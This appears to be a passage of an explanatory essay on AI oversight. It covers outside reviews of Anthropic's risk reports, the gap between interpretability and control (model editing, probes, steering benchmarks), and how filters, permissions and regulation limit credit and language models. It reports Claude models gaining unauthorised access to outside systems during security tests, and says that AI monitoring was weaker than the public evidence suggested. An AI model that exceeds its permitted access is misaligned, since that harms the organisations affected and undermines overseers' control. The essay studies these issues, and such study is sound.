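METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before it had staff inside the company. For a pilot in 2025, METR received an unredacted report, a draft internal review of it and written answers to questions, and it interviewed key employees. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. After seeing non-public material, METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim.

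In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers didn't intend. METR published the review five days after Anthropic announced the new access, but the reviewers had worked under older terms. They saw only the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could veto or redact anything they wrote. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication review.

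Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

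This illustrates how even modest access can help. Someone who read only the public report would have thought too highly of the monitoring. The review corrects that impression, but its readers can't see the examples, so they can't judge whether METR interpreted them fairly or how serious the weaknesses are.

The problem is clearer in the question of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR studied this between August and October 2026, using internal data and staff interviews, in work separate from the new embedded arrangement. It estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside that estimate, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's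 early warning threshold.

Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed which evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to a METR statement reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR considered ideal.

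The right to describe redactions is valuable even when the redacted material stays secret. Earlier in 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR was allowed to say in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, nothing redacted was important to its conclusions. Without that statement, readers could not distinguish the report from one whose main evidence was redacted, and so could not give it more weight.

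Preparing for an outside check can also expose mistakes before the outsider reads anything. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while assembling material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Anthropic might not have noticed the omission if METR hadn't been due to see the transcripts.

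### Are the reasons for secrecy good enough?

Companies that limit disclosure usually appeal to trade secrets, security or the risk that people will game the system.

A bank that published its scoring model would be giving a valuable trade secret to competitors, which justifies keeping the model from them but not from a regulator bound by confidentiality. The company also shouldn't decide what counts as a secret, because the details it calls commercially sensitive may be the ones that would embarrass it. CNA reports that information AI companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to assessing a model's risks.

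Security gives developers of advanced models a stronger reason to withhold information than it gives a lender. Anthropic says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave two reasons for the heavy redactions in November: the evidence was commercially sensitive, and publishing it might show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

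Both reasons are plausible, but the public can't tell how much Anthropic would have withheld for security alone. METR can see the passages and object in public if it thinks Anthropic has cut too much. It would be better still if someone other than Anthropic made the final decision on what to cut, as the GDPR requires for trade secrets. A second evaluator with the same access could examine the hidden evidence and report whether it agreed with METR.

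Gaming is mainly a concern for scoring systems, where borrowers who know the formula may raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. This is a fair reason to withhold exact thresholds for factors that are easy to change, but not to hide the effect of debts, since applicants who pay off their debts become safer borrowers. Secrecy also makes it easier for the bank to slant its explanations, which is why Busuioc and colleagues prefer raw records to summaries. A regulator who sees the formula in confidence can check the bank's explanations without helping applicants game their scores.

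## Does explaining a model give control over it?

A regulator with full access to a bank's scoring model might confirm that the bank's explanations are true and still object to what the model does. Someone would then have to use what the regulator learned to correct the model. Working out what a system is doing and changing it are different abilities, and control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and processes, treats them separately.

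Imagine a machine with two internal quantities, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5, and a display that shows both. At each step the operator chooses an input u, and the quantities change as follows:

x₁ → x₁ + u

x₂ → x₂

The operator can bring x₁ to any value, but no input changes x₂, which stays at 5. Engineers call a system observable if you can work out its internal state from its outputs, and controllable if its inputs can bring that state to any chosen value. This machine is observable but not controllable. It would be controllable but not observable if it had an extra input that changed x₂ and a display that showed only x₁.

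For AI models this is only an analogy. Anyone who has the weights can change all of them, so nothing in the model is out of reach the way x₂ is. The hard part is finding a change that produces the desired behaviour without affecting the rest, and an explanation may or may not help with that.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Model editing means changing a few of a model's weights to alter one fact or behaviour without retraining. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the seemingly natural approach of finding where a model stores a fact and editing the weights there. They used GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion weights.

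To locate a fact, they used a method called causal tracing. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", it works like this:

1. Run the prompt and record the probability of the right answer, "Seattle" (0.923).
2. Add random noise to the words "The Space Needle" and run it again. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but copy in the original activations at a few neighbouring layers.
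4. See how far the probability recovers. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the fact.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts and then tried to overwrite each one at several different layers. At most layers, the tracing results had almost no correlation with whether the edit succeeded. At layer 6, where the editing method is usually applied, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

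Edits scored above 96% on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to predict. So editors didn't need to know where the fact was, perhaps because a layer can supply a new answer whether or not it held the old one. The researchers also designed a version of the task that closely matched the tracing procedure. Tracing did predict success there, but always editing an early-to-middle layer was still the better strategy.

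A successful edit can also be narrower than it looks. Joshi and colleagues cite research in which edited models went back to the old answer when someone rephrased the question.

### Readable signals that did not fix mistakes

More recent studies have looked at models that give wrong answers even though a probe can read relevant information from their activations. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested two open language models on medical triage, which means picking out the patients who need urgent care. Of the 400 short cases, 144 involved a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the 144. But a probe trained on its activations, when given one hazardous and one harmless case, scored the hazardous one higher 98.2% of the time.

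Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the misses using what they could read. Besides Qwen, they tested Steerling-8B, a model whose designers built labelled medical concepts into it so that users could adjust them.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off hazard-related concepts (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Switching off random concepts (Steerling) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
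| Fixing 20 hazard-related features of a sparse autoencoder at high values (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Pushing activations strongly towards those of detected hazards (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The best method therefore corrected about a quarter of the misses. These counts also exclude the 256 harmless cases, where a strong push towards "hazard" could have caused false alarms.

The gap between the hazards the probe could detect and those flagged in Qwen's output is probably smaller than the 53 percentage points Basu and colleagues report. They subtract the share of hazards flagged (45%) from a different kind of measure, a score for ranking pairs of cases. They also acknowledge that their software missed some of Qwen's warnings because of their wording, and that better software raises the 45% to 73%.

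The mix of cases could also have made the probe's task easier. A doctor wrote 200 of them, and 132 of those were hazards. The other 200 were real patient messages, of which only 12 were hazards. A probe that only told the two sources apart would score about 83% on the ranking test. If the probe and the autoencoder features partly reflected writing style, it would be less surprising that adjusting the features had no effect on triage.

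Liu (2026) studied a weaker signal in more detail in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answered some medical exam questions correctly in at least six of ten attempts but got them wrong in other attempts after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common type. Liu tried 29 ways of using such signals to steer the model on 1,273 questions, and its accuracy hardly changed.

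The likely reason is that the signal overlapped with activity the model needs to answer correctly. When Liu erased the direction that carried the signal, accuracy fell by 3.6 points, whereas erasing random directions made almost no difference. Taking the most common of ten answers, a much simpler remedy that doesn't require looking inside the model, raised accuracy by 7.4 points.

### Why a good probe can be a poor handle

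*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, distinguishes three easily confused properties. A feature is *weakly decodable* if a probe can read it from new inputs similar to those in its training data. It is *strongly decodable* if the same probe still works after someone deliberately changes the input. It is *steerable* if shifting the activations until the probe reads a new value has the same effect as changing the input itself. If a probe is trained only on scenes where the robot's target is a red mug, the feature it reads might be only weakly decodable, because the probe could have just learned to find the mug.

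For a probe that computes w · z + b from activations z, the smallest shift that makes it read a target value t is

z′ = z + ((t − w · z − b) / ‖w‖²) w

This shift always changes the probe's reading, but it changes the model's answer only if later layers use the same direction. Suppose one number in the activations is 1 for every hazard, but the model's answer depends on a different number, which is 1 for some hazards and 0 for the rest. A probe that reads the first number will detect every hazard, including those the model misses, but raising that number further will not correct any of the misses.

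*Representation Without Control* (2026) warns of this possibility. Liu's signal seems to have had the opposite problem, since it was too closely tied to the rest of the computation to be changed separately.

Signals like these can still be useful warnings. Liu's correctness probe helped identify answers the model should withhold, although it was only modestly better than existing measures of uncertainty. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) found that probes applied early in a model's reasoning could predict well above chance whether the final answer would be right. A bank could use such a probe to send doubtful cases to a loan officer without changing the model.

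### Steering without understanding

It is also possible to change a model's behaviour without being able to explain it. The simplest kind of steering vector takes five steps to make and use. To make a model more polite, for example, a researcher would:

1. collect polite and blunt replies,
2. run both sets through the model and record the activations at one layer,
3. average each set and subtract the blunt average from the polite one, which gives a vector v,
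4. add a multiple of v to the activations at that layer whenever the model runs, and
5. try several multiples and keep the one that works best on separate prompts.

In symbols, the activations h become

h + αv

where α sets the strength. If the polite replies average (3, 1) and the blunt ones (1, 2), then v is (2, −1). With α = 0.5, activations of (1, 1) become (2, 0.5). Nobody has to know what either number means.

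Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, compared steering with reading in six models on 12 simple tasks, such as forming plurals and naming capital cities. The steering vectors came from comparing prompts with and without worked examples of the task. To check whether the right answer could be read from a model's earlier layers, Nadaf used the logit lens, which applies to those layers the step that normally turns the model's final activations into words.

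In ten of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though the answer couldn't be read with the logit lens at any layer. In only three, the answer was readable but steering failed. In the other 59, reading and steering either both worked or both failed. A more flexible decoder could recover the answer in five of the first ten cases, so whether an answer counts as readable depends partly on the tool used to read it.

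The opposite pattern, where information is readable but steering fails, was rare in Nadaf's tests but appeared in both medical studies. The difference in tasks may explain this. Nadaf's vectors mostly prompted models to do things they could already do, and steering worked best on tasks where the models did well without it. Correcting a wrong diagnosis is much harder than getting a model to write "mice" instead of "mouse".

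### How well does steering work?

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with two ordinary ways of changing a model's behaviour: prompting, which means asking for the behaviour, and fine-tuning. It used versions of Google's open Gemma 2 model with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. The models had to work each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into replies to unrelated instructions. Another language model gave each reply separate marks of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. A zero on any of the three made the combined score zero.

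The methods were also tested on detecting the concepts in text, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages, as described above | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
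| Probe direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. When Wu and colleagues chose autoencoder features by how well they detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Prompting's advantage over steering may also grow with model size. Prompting scored about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma model and about 1.07 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1, the best steering method, did not improve.

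In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders. They chose and labelled features using tags from online forum posts, and set the steering strength separately for each feature. Steering then came close to LoRA's score on the larger Gemma but remained below prompting. Some of this gain may have come from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher with the new labels. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

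Mentioning a bridge is a rather artificial task. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested steering on more practical tasks. The results below are for Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, in that order.

| Task (% successful) | No intervention | Prompting | Best steering method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a rule about the form of the reply | 3.2 / 0.5 / 0.5 | 95.6 / 90.9 / 89.9 | 39.3 / 28.0 / 34.0 |
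| Using software tools over several turns | 8.3 / 3.0 / 0.5 | 9.5 / 4.7 / 1.0 | 10.5 / 7.0 / 1.2 |
| Solving maths problems | 81.4 / 48.6 / 50.4 | 79.3 / 52.1 / 47.9 | 84.3 / 51.8 / 51.1 |
| Judging whether an agent's action is safe | 37.2 / 34.7 / 33.8 | 46.9 / 51.1 / 48.9 | 48.3 / 46.1 / 51.1 |

The last column favors steering because it shows the best of five or six methods for each model, chosen after the results were known. Even so, steering beat prompting only sometimes, and by small margins. Neither approach made these models useful judges on the safety task, where random guessing would be right about half the time.

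The largest gap between prompting and steering was in following rules, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding commas. When the rule was to end the reply with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!", every steering method failed every time on all three models. Prompting has a built-in advantage here because developers train these models to follow written instructions, but for a bank deciding how to control a model, that is a good reason to start with a prompt.

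The fifth task was to shorten a model's reasoning without making its answers worse. On Llama, the strongest steering method cut the length by 22.8%, but accuracy fell from 50.6% to 33.8%. Prompting cut the length by 29.6%, and accuracy was 47.2%.

### What can one infer when steering works?

When steering does work, researchers often conclude that the model "represents" honesty, say, or that it has a refusal variable. Joshi and colleagues argue that this goes too far. A successful test establishes that

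p(output | h := h + αv) changes with α

Adding the vector v changes how likely the model is to produce a given output. The stronger claim is that v matches an internal variable for one specific concept and the model uses this variable when nobody is steering it.

Several other explanations fit the same result. Suppose the bank's analysts make a vector from approved and refused loan files, find that adding it produces more approvals, and call it the creditworthiness vector. If the approved files were also more cheerful in tone, the vector may work by making the model more agreeable. Other vectors may work too. Nadaf cites a study that found more than 800 vectors, nearly all at right angles to one another, that induced the same behaviour. They can hardly all be the single variable the model uses for that behaviour. Steering can also push activations into states that no prompt could produce,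 according to a proof Liu cites, and the model's behaviour in those states may reveal little about how it normally works.

Joshi and colleagues also suggest testing whether the vector still works on different kinds of prompts, affects its own concept without disturbing others, and combines predictably with other changes. For example, the analysts could check whether their vector also makes the model more generous in tasks unrelated to credit.

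This kind of overstatement seems common. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding as one risk of using this research for safety.

### When understanding has helped

Understanding can still make control easier. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used the logit lens to predict which concepts could be steered, and at which layer. Across 24 matched sets of prompts, steering worked better on concepts that were more readable, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 on five models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the continent a place belongs to was easy to read and to steer, but whether a number is odd or even was neither.

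Billa also tried to make two small models answer "Paris" to prompts whose answer was London. Steering at the layer indicated by the readings changed the answers, but steering at the middle layer, the usual choice, did not. This is useful because researchers would otherwise have to find the right layer by trial and error.

The prediction has limits. Billa tested only single-token answers, and when concepts were compared across prompts that differed in format and number of possible answers, the correlation fell to 0.18, which could easily be due to chance. Nadaf's ten cases, where steering worked although the logit lens found no answer, are not clear counterexamples, because the two kinds of vector have different effects. Billa's push the model towards a particular word, so it makes sense that they work where that word is readable. Nadaf's seem to specify a task, and did not correspond to sensible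 words even when they worked.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that tests can show that a model fails but not why, and that knowing the cause narrows down the possible repairs. In one of their examples, researchers used influence functions, which estimate how each training example affects a model's behaviour, to find demonstrations that were making a robot perform worse. Training on a selected 33% of the original data gave the best results reported at the time. Earlier work had used the same technique to find mislabelled training examples and improve accuracy.

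The newsgroup classifier that LIME showed was relying on irrelevant words is similar. In each case, the explanation identified something the developers could remove, but the repair came from changing the training data and retraining. A bank that buys its model usually can't do that and would have to take the finding to the seller.

Orgad and colleagues concede that such successes are a relatively small fraction of the research. They want researchers to test the repairs they propose, compare them with prompting and fine-tuning, and check that they don't damage the model's other abilities. By that standard, the steering methods in AxBench and most of those in RealControlBench would need much more work.

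### Average behaviour and guarantees

Even when an intervention works, the evidence is usually its average effect on a set of tested prompts, which can hide cases that got worse. In Nadaf's experiments, steering almost never lowered a model's average accuracy on a task, but Nadaf notes that this is compatible with earlier findings that steering has the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs. The best method in the triage study corrected 19 missed hazards but made the model miss four it had previously detected.

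A guarantee is a different kind of claim. If B is the set of forbidden outputs, an average improvement means that

the share of outputs in B falls across the tested inputs

whereas a guarantee means that

for every input the system accepts, the output is not in B

Suppose a bank's language model cites nationality in one refusal letter in 100, and steering reduces this to one in 10,000. If the bank sends 200,000 refusals a year, about 20 people will still receive such a letter.

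More testing can't turn the improvement into a guarantee. If the bank checks 3,000 letters and finds no mention of nationality, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Even that limit holds only for applications like those tested, and an unusual one could trigger behaviour that never appeared in the test.

A complete account of the model's computation could in principle support a guarantee, but attribution graphs and similar methods explain only part of a single answer. The bank could more easily use separate software to block every letter that mentions a nationality, and it wouldn't need to understand the model to do so. If the software recognised every mention, no letter sent would contain one, but nationality could still have influenced the decision.

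## What does limit an AI system's behaviour?

A rule about loans, like a filter on letters, can work whatever model the bank uses. For example, the bank could approve an application only if it scores at least 0.4 and the applicant has a verified income. It could apply this rule to either of the credit models described earlier, A and B, which gave an applicant identical SHAP values even though model A would refuse the loan after one missed payment and model B would approve it.

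Model A already refuses everyone without a verified income, so the rule changes none of its decisions. Model B gives 0.5 to people who have no verified income but have never missed a payment, and the rule turns those approvals into refusals. The bank can now be certain that nobody gets a loan without a verified income, even if it has no explanation of its model and doesn't know which of the two it has. But the rule changes nothing else, so the two models still disagree about people who have a verified income and a missed payment.

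A bank can put limits inside the model, around it, or on what it uses the model for.

### Limits inside a credit model

One way to limit a model from the inside is to make it additive:

score = b + f₁(income) + f₂(debts) + f₃(missed payments) + …

Here b is a constant, and each function depends on one feature, so the bank can draw each function as a curve. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that each feature's contribution is very easy to isolate in such a model, because the model only adds them up. A model of this form cannot treat combinations of features specially, so a missed payment lowers every applicant's score by the same number of points, whatever they earn.

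Neither model A nor model B is additive. If the bank had guaranteed an additive model, the applicant could have learned much more from the same SHAP values. Half of all applicants meet each condition, so a SHAP value of 0.375 would mean that meeting a condition adds 0.375 to the baseline of 0.25 and failing it subtracts 0.375. Someone who failed only one condition would score 0.25 and be refused. The calculation is this simple only because each condition has two possible values.

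An additive model can still behave badly. The curve for address might be so steep that the bank rejects every application from one district. But the bank can see that curve and flatten it, so that address adds nothing to anyone's score. Other features that vary with address, such as the type of housing, may still put the same people at a disadvantage.

A monotonicity requirement is looser. It fixes only the direction in which a feature can move the result. If predicted risk may never fall as debt rises, then

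risk(x) ≤ risk(x′)

whenever x′ is the same application with more debt. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, describes how software enforces this in gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees. When a tree splits applicants by debt, the software rejects any split that would give the more indebted group a lower risk. It also bounds the values in later branches so that they can't reverse the order. If no single tree lets risk fall as debt rises, their sum can't either.

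The guarantee covers every possible application, including ones unlike anything in the training data. If the requirement applies to income, an applicant who is told that £45,000 would have secured the loan knows that £50,000 would have too, provided nothing else changes. But the requirement works only for numeric features. Districts have no natural order, so a monotone model can still refuse everyone from a particular district. The requirement also doesn't distinguish model A from model B, because in both, meeting a condition never lowers the score.

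### What do these limits cost?

Koklev trained gradient boosting models with and without monotonicity requirements on five public datasets, using three software libraries. One performance measure was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Another was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability of default and the outcome, where lower is better. The losses below are averaged over the three libraries and are relative, so a 1.1% loss would lower an AUC of 0.800 to about 0.791.

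| Dataset | Training cases | Features constrained | Loss in AUC | Brier score worse by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club (peer-to-peer loans) | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit (consumer credit) | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| German consumer credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |

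Koklev concludes that the requirements barely reduce performance on large datasets. That is true of the two largest, but five datasets are too few to show that size is the reason. The smallest one also had a small average loss, though with only 300 test cases, that result could be due to chance. The Polish data differ from the rest in several ways, since they concern companies and have the most features and constraints. They also show why AUC alone can mislead. The constrained models ranked companies nearly as well as the unconstrained ones, but their probabilities were noticeably less accurate, and banks use those probabilities to set interest rates and capital.

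In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that explanations of black-box models can mislead, and that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. According to Koklev, her work reviews several cases in which interpretable models matched or beat black boxes on accuracy once their designers had made good use of knowledge about the subject. Witzel, Gonnet and Snider, who work for a company with its own technique for building explainable models, take a similar view in *Explainable AI Policy* (2024). They want policymakers to distinguish built-in explanation from explanation after the fact, especially where the stakes are high.

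The case for opaque models is that they can be more accurate, and errors also hurt people. A lender using a less accurate credit model refuses more borrowers who would have repaid and lends to more who can't. Koklev cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods on eight retail credit datasets, in which combinations of many models beat the traditional techniques. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that banning complex models that clearly perform better could stop banks and insurers from managing risks well and improving customer service.

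More recent comparisons suggest that the penalty depends on the data. *XNNTab* (2025) tested several models on seven datasets and scored how well they classified cases on a scale from 0 to 1. The better of two traditional interpretable models, logistic regression and a decision tree, trailed the best opaque model by 0.015 on one dataset and by 0.19 on another. XNNTab itself, a neural network that uses a sparse autoencoder to make its features readable, came within 0.02 of the best opaque model on six datasets and trailed by 0.064 on the seventh. Its designers class it as fully interpretable, but that depends on whether its features are labelled accurately, and such labels are often unreliable.

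Additive models can also do well if they use boosting to fit the curves. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls them competitive with leading opaque methods, based on a benchmark from the makers of the software. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that boosted additive models were among the best at predicting quantities. Methods that search for very compact models took much longer to train, a burden on developers that accuracy figures don't measure.

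*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes one study of 16 pharmaceutical tasks, in which interpretable models were somewhat less accurate, and another of real policy problems, which found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. So a bank building a credit model from a table of applicants' data has no good reason to assume it needs a black box. It can train both kinds of model on its own records and compare their accuracy.

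### A language model built around named concepts

An additive model of a few dozen features cannot write a letter, so interpretable language models need a different design. The most developed example is Steerling-8B, the model from the earlier medical triage tests. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues describe how their company, Guide Labs, built it.

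They first used an automated system to label more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 named concepts, such as "ranked-choice ballot counting". They then inserted a new stage just before the model chooses its words. This stage splits the model's final internal state h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for named concepts, u is a similar sum for concepts that the model found by itself, and ε is whatever is left over. The last step is linear, so the score for each candidate word splits in the same way:

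score(y) = k · W(y) + u · W(y) + ε · W(y)

where W(y) is the list of numbers the model uses to score word y. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts can contribute to each token, and the size of each contribution is exact. A bank using such a model could read off how much the concept "unpaid debts" added to the score for the word "refuse".

The design guarantees that the sum is correct, but not that each concept is labelled correctly. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. They also don't claim that the whole model is understandable. The layers that determine which concepts are active are as opaque as those of an ordinary network.

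*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between rewarding a model in training for satisfying a requirement, which only encourages it to do so, and building the requirement into the architecture, which guarantees it for every input. Steerling's architecture guarantees the addition, but its training only encourages concepts to match their names.

The design doesn't limit what Steerling can write, because it includes the leftover part, ε. Since ε is defined as h minus the other two parts, the three always add up to h, and the last step receives what it would have received without the new stage. A stricter design would drop ε and the unnamed concepts, so that only named concepts could affect the output. Barbiero and colleagues treat it as a condition of interpretability that nothing else should change the result once the concepts are fixed.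 When Guide Labs removed only ε from a smaller test model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, settled at about 31% instead of 36% (guessing would give 25%), so they kept it.

In the finished model, concepts account for about 88% of the score on average, and 89% after training to follow instructions. Both figures combine named and unnamed concepts, so the share a reader could understand from the labels may be much lower.

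It is hard to determine how much the design reduces performance. On seven standard tests, Steerling averaged 51.6%, compared with 48.2% to 67.3% for six open models of similar size. After further training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6% on a set of six tests, while five comparable models averaged between 27.9% and 55.4%. The other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, which could explain much of the gap. Madsen and colleagues also trained small models with and without the concept stage, and describe the difference in performance as small and constant across model sizes. But the concept stage made up as much as 89% of the smallest models, which distorts the comparison. Nobody has built a model of this kind at the size of today's leading ones. Barbiero and colleagues go further and call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability an artefact of model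 design, reporting that their own interpretable language models match equivalent opaque ones.

Adjusting Steerling's named concepts worked poorly in the triage tests, so a bank that wanted to stop Steerling from mentioning nationality would still need a filter.

### Filters, permissions and human approval

Limits around a model control what goes in, what comes out and how the output is used, without changing the model itself. They suit a bank that bought its model, because the bank can add them without the seller's help.

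| Limit | What the bank can guarantee | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter that deletes nationality from the file | The model never sees that entry | It infers nationality from a name or a foreign employer |
| Output filter that blocks letters mentioning nationality | No letter the filter recognises goes out | A new wording slips through, or nationality affects the decision without appearing in the letter |
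| Permission to read files but not to make payments | The model can't pay out a loan, whatever it writes | It misuses what it can do, for instance by marking files as incomplete |
| Human approval of every refusal | No refusal takes effect until a person agrees | The person approves without checking, and wrong approvals of loans go unseen |

Filters usually examine one case at a time, so they can't catch a fault that shows only across many cases. If a model refuses 60% of applicants from one district and 20% from everywhere else, each decision letter may be unobjectionable on its own. Someone has to compare the refusal rates to find the pattern.

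Permissions are the firmest of these limits because they don't depend on recognising bad content. A model with no connection to the payment system can't make a payment, even if an applicant hides an instruction to do so in a letter. However, permissions depend on the software that enforces them, and in 2026 Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Permissions also have to be broad enough for the model to do its job, so it can still make mistakes with the access it has.

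Some apparent limits only make unwanted output less likely. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention supplying a language model with relevant documents to confine its answers to them. This often improves the answers, but the model can still add something it learned in training. The bank would need a separate check that each statement in a letter appears in the documents.

Human approval depends most on how people behave. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability*, 77% of a panel of 30 experts disagreed with the statement that effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability. Several warned that without explanations, human overseers end up rubber-stamping. This is informed opinion, not a measurement, and explanations can also make rubber-stamping worse, as they did for the medical students advised by GPT-4.

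It would help more to compare how often people reject the system's output in practice and in testing, as the article recommends. Suppose loan officers overturned eight refusals in every 100 during a trial but only one in 100 a year later. The model may have improved, or the officers may have stopped checking. The bank can find out by slipping in some refusals it knows to be wrong and counting how many the officers catch.

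### What the AI Act requires besides transparency

The AI Act treats these limits separately from explanation. Article 13, on transparency, is one of its requirements for high-risk systems, and a provider that satisfies it can still fail the others.

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and remove or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. Any remaining risk must be acceptable. The provider must also test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance.

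Article 14, as MIT Sloan Management Review summarises it, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Interpreting the output requires some kind of explanation, but the overseer can change an outcome only through the powers to override and stop, which don't require one.

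Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system has to cope with errors, faults and attacks such as tampering with its training data.

Suppose the seller of a credit model discovers that the model makes many more mistakes about people with short credit histories. Article 13 requires the seller to warn the bank. Article 9 also requires the seller to try to reduce the problem, perhaps by collecting more data or by making the system pass such applications to a loan officer. If the error rate remains too high, the model does not meet Article 15, despite the warning.

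These articles are less definite than a rule about verified income. They set no maximum error rate for credit models, and words such as "acceptable" and "appropriate" leave a lot to technical standards and the provider's judgement. Article 14 requires the provider to make an override possible, but a bank gains nothing from the override if its officers never use it.

### Limits on what a model may be used for

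Supervisors can also leave a model alone and restrict what depends on it. The output floor for bank capital is the clearest example. Under Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital, a bank may calculate its risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, adjusted for risk) with its own models. Once the rules are fully phased in, the figure it uses can't fall below 72.5% of the figure from a standard formula:

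figure used = max(model's figure, 0.725 × standard figure)

If the standard formula gives €100 million and the bank's model gives €60 million, the bank has to use €72.5 million, because the floor is 72.5% of the standard figure. A fault in the model cannot push the figure below that. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that complex AI models could face a higher floor than traditional ones, though this is not the position of the Bank for International Settlements. With a floor of 85%, the bank would have to use €85 million.

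A floor is a crude safeguard, and it doesn't protect applicants. If the true risk in this example required €120 million of capital, the bank would still hold too little. The floor also applies to the total, so it can't correct a model that rates safe borrowers as risky and risky ones as safe.

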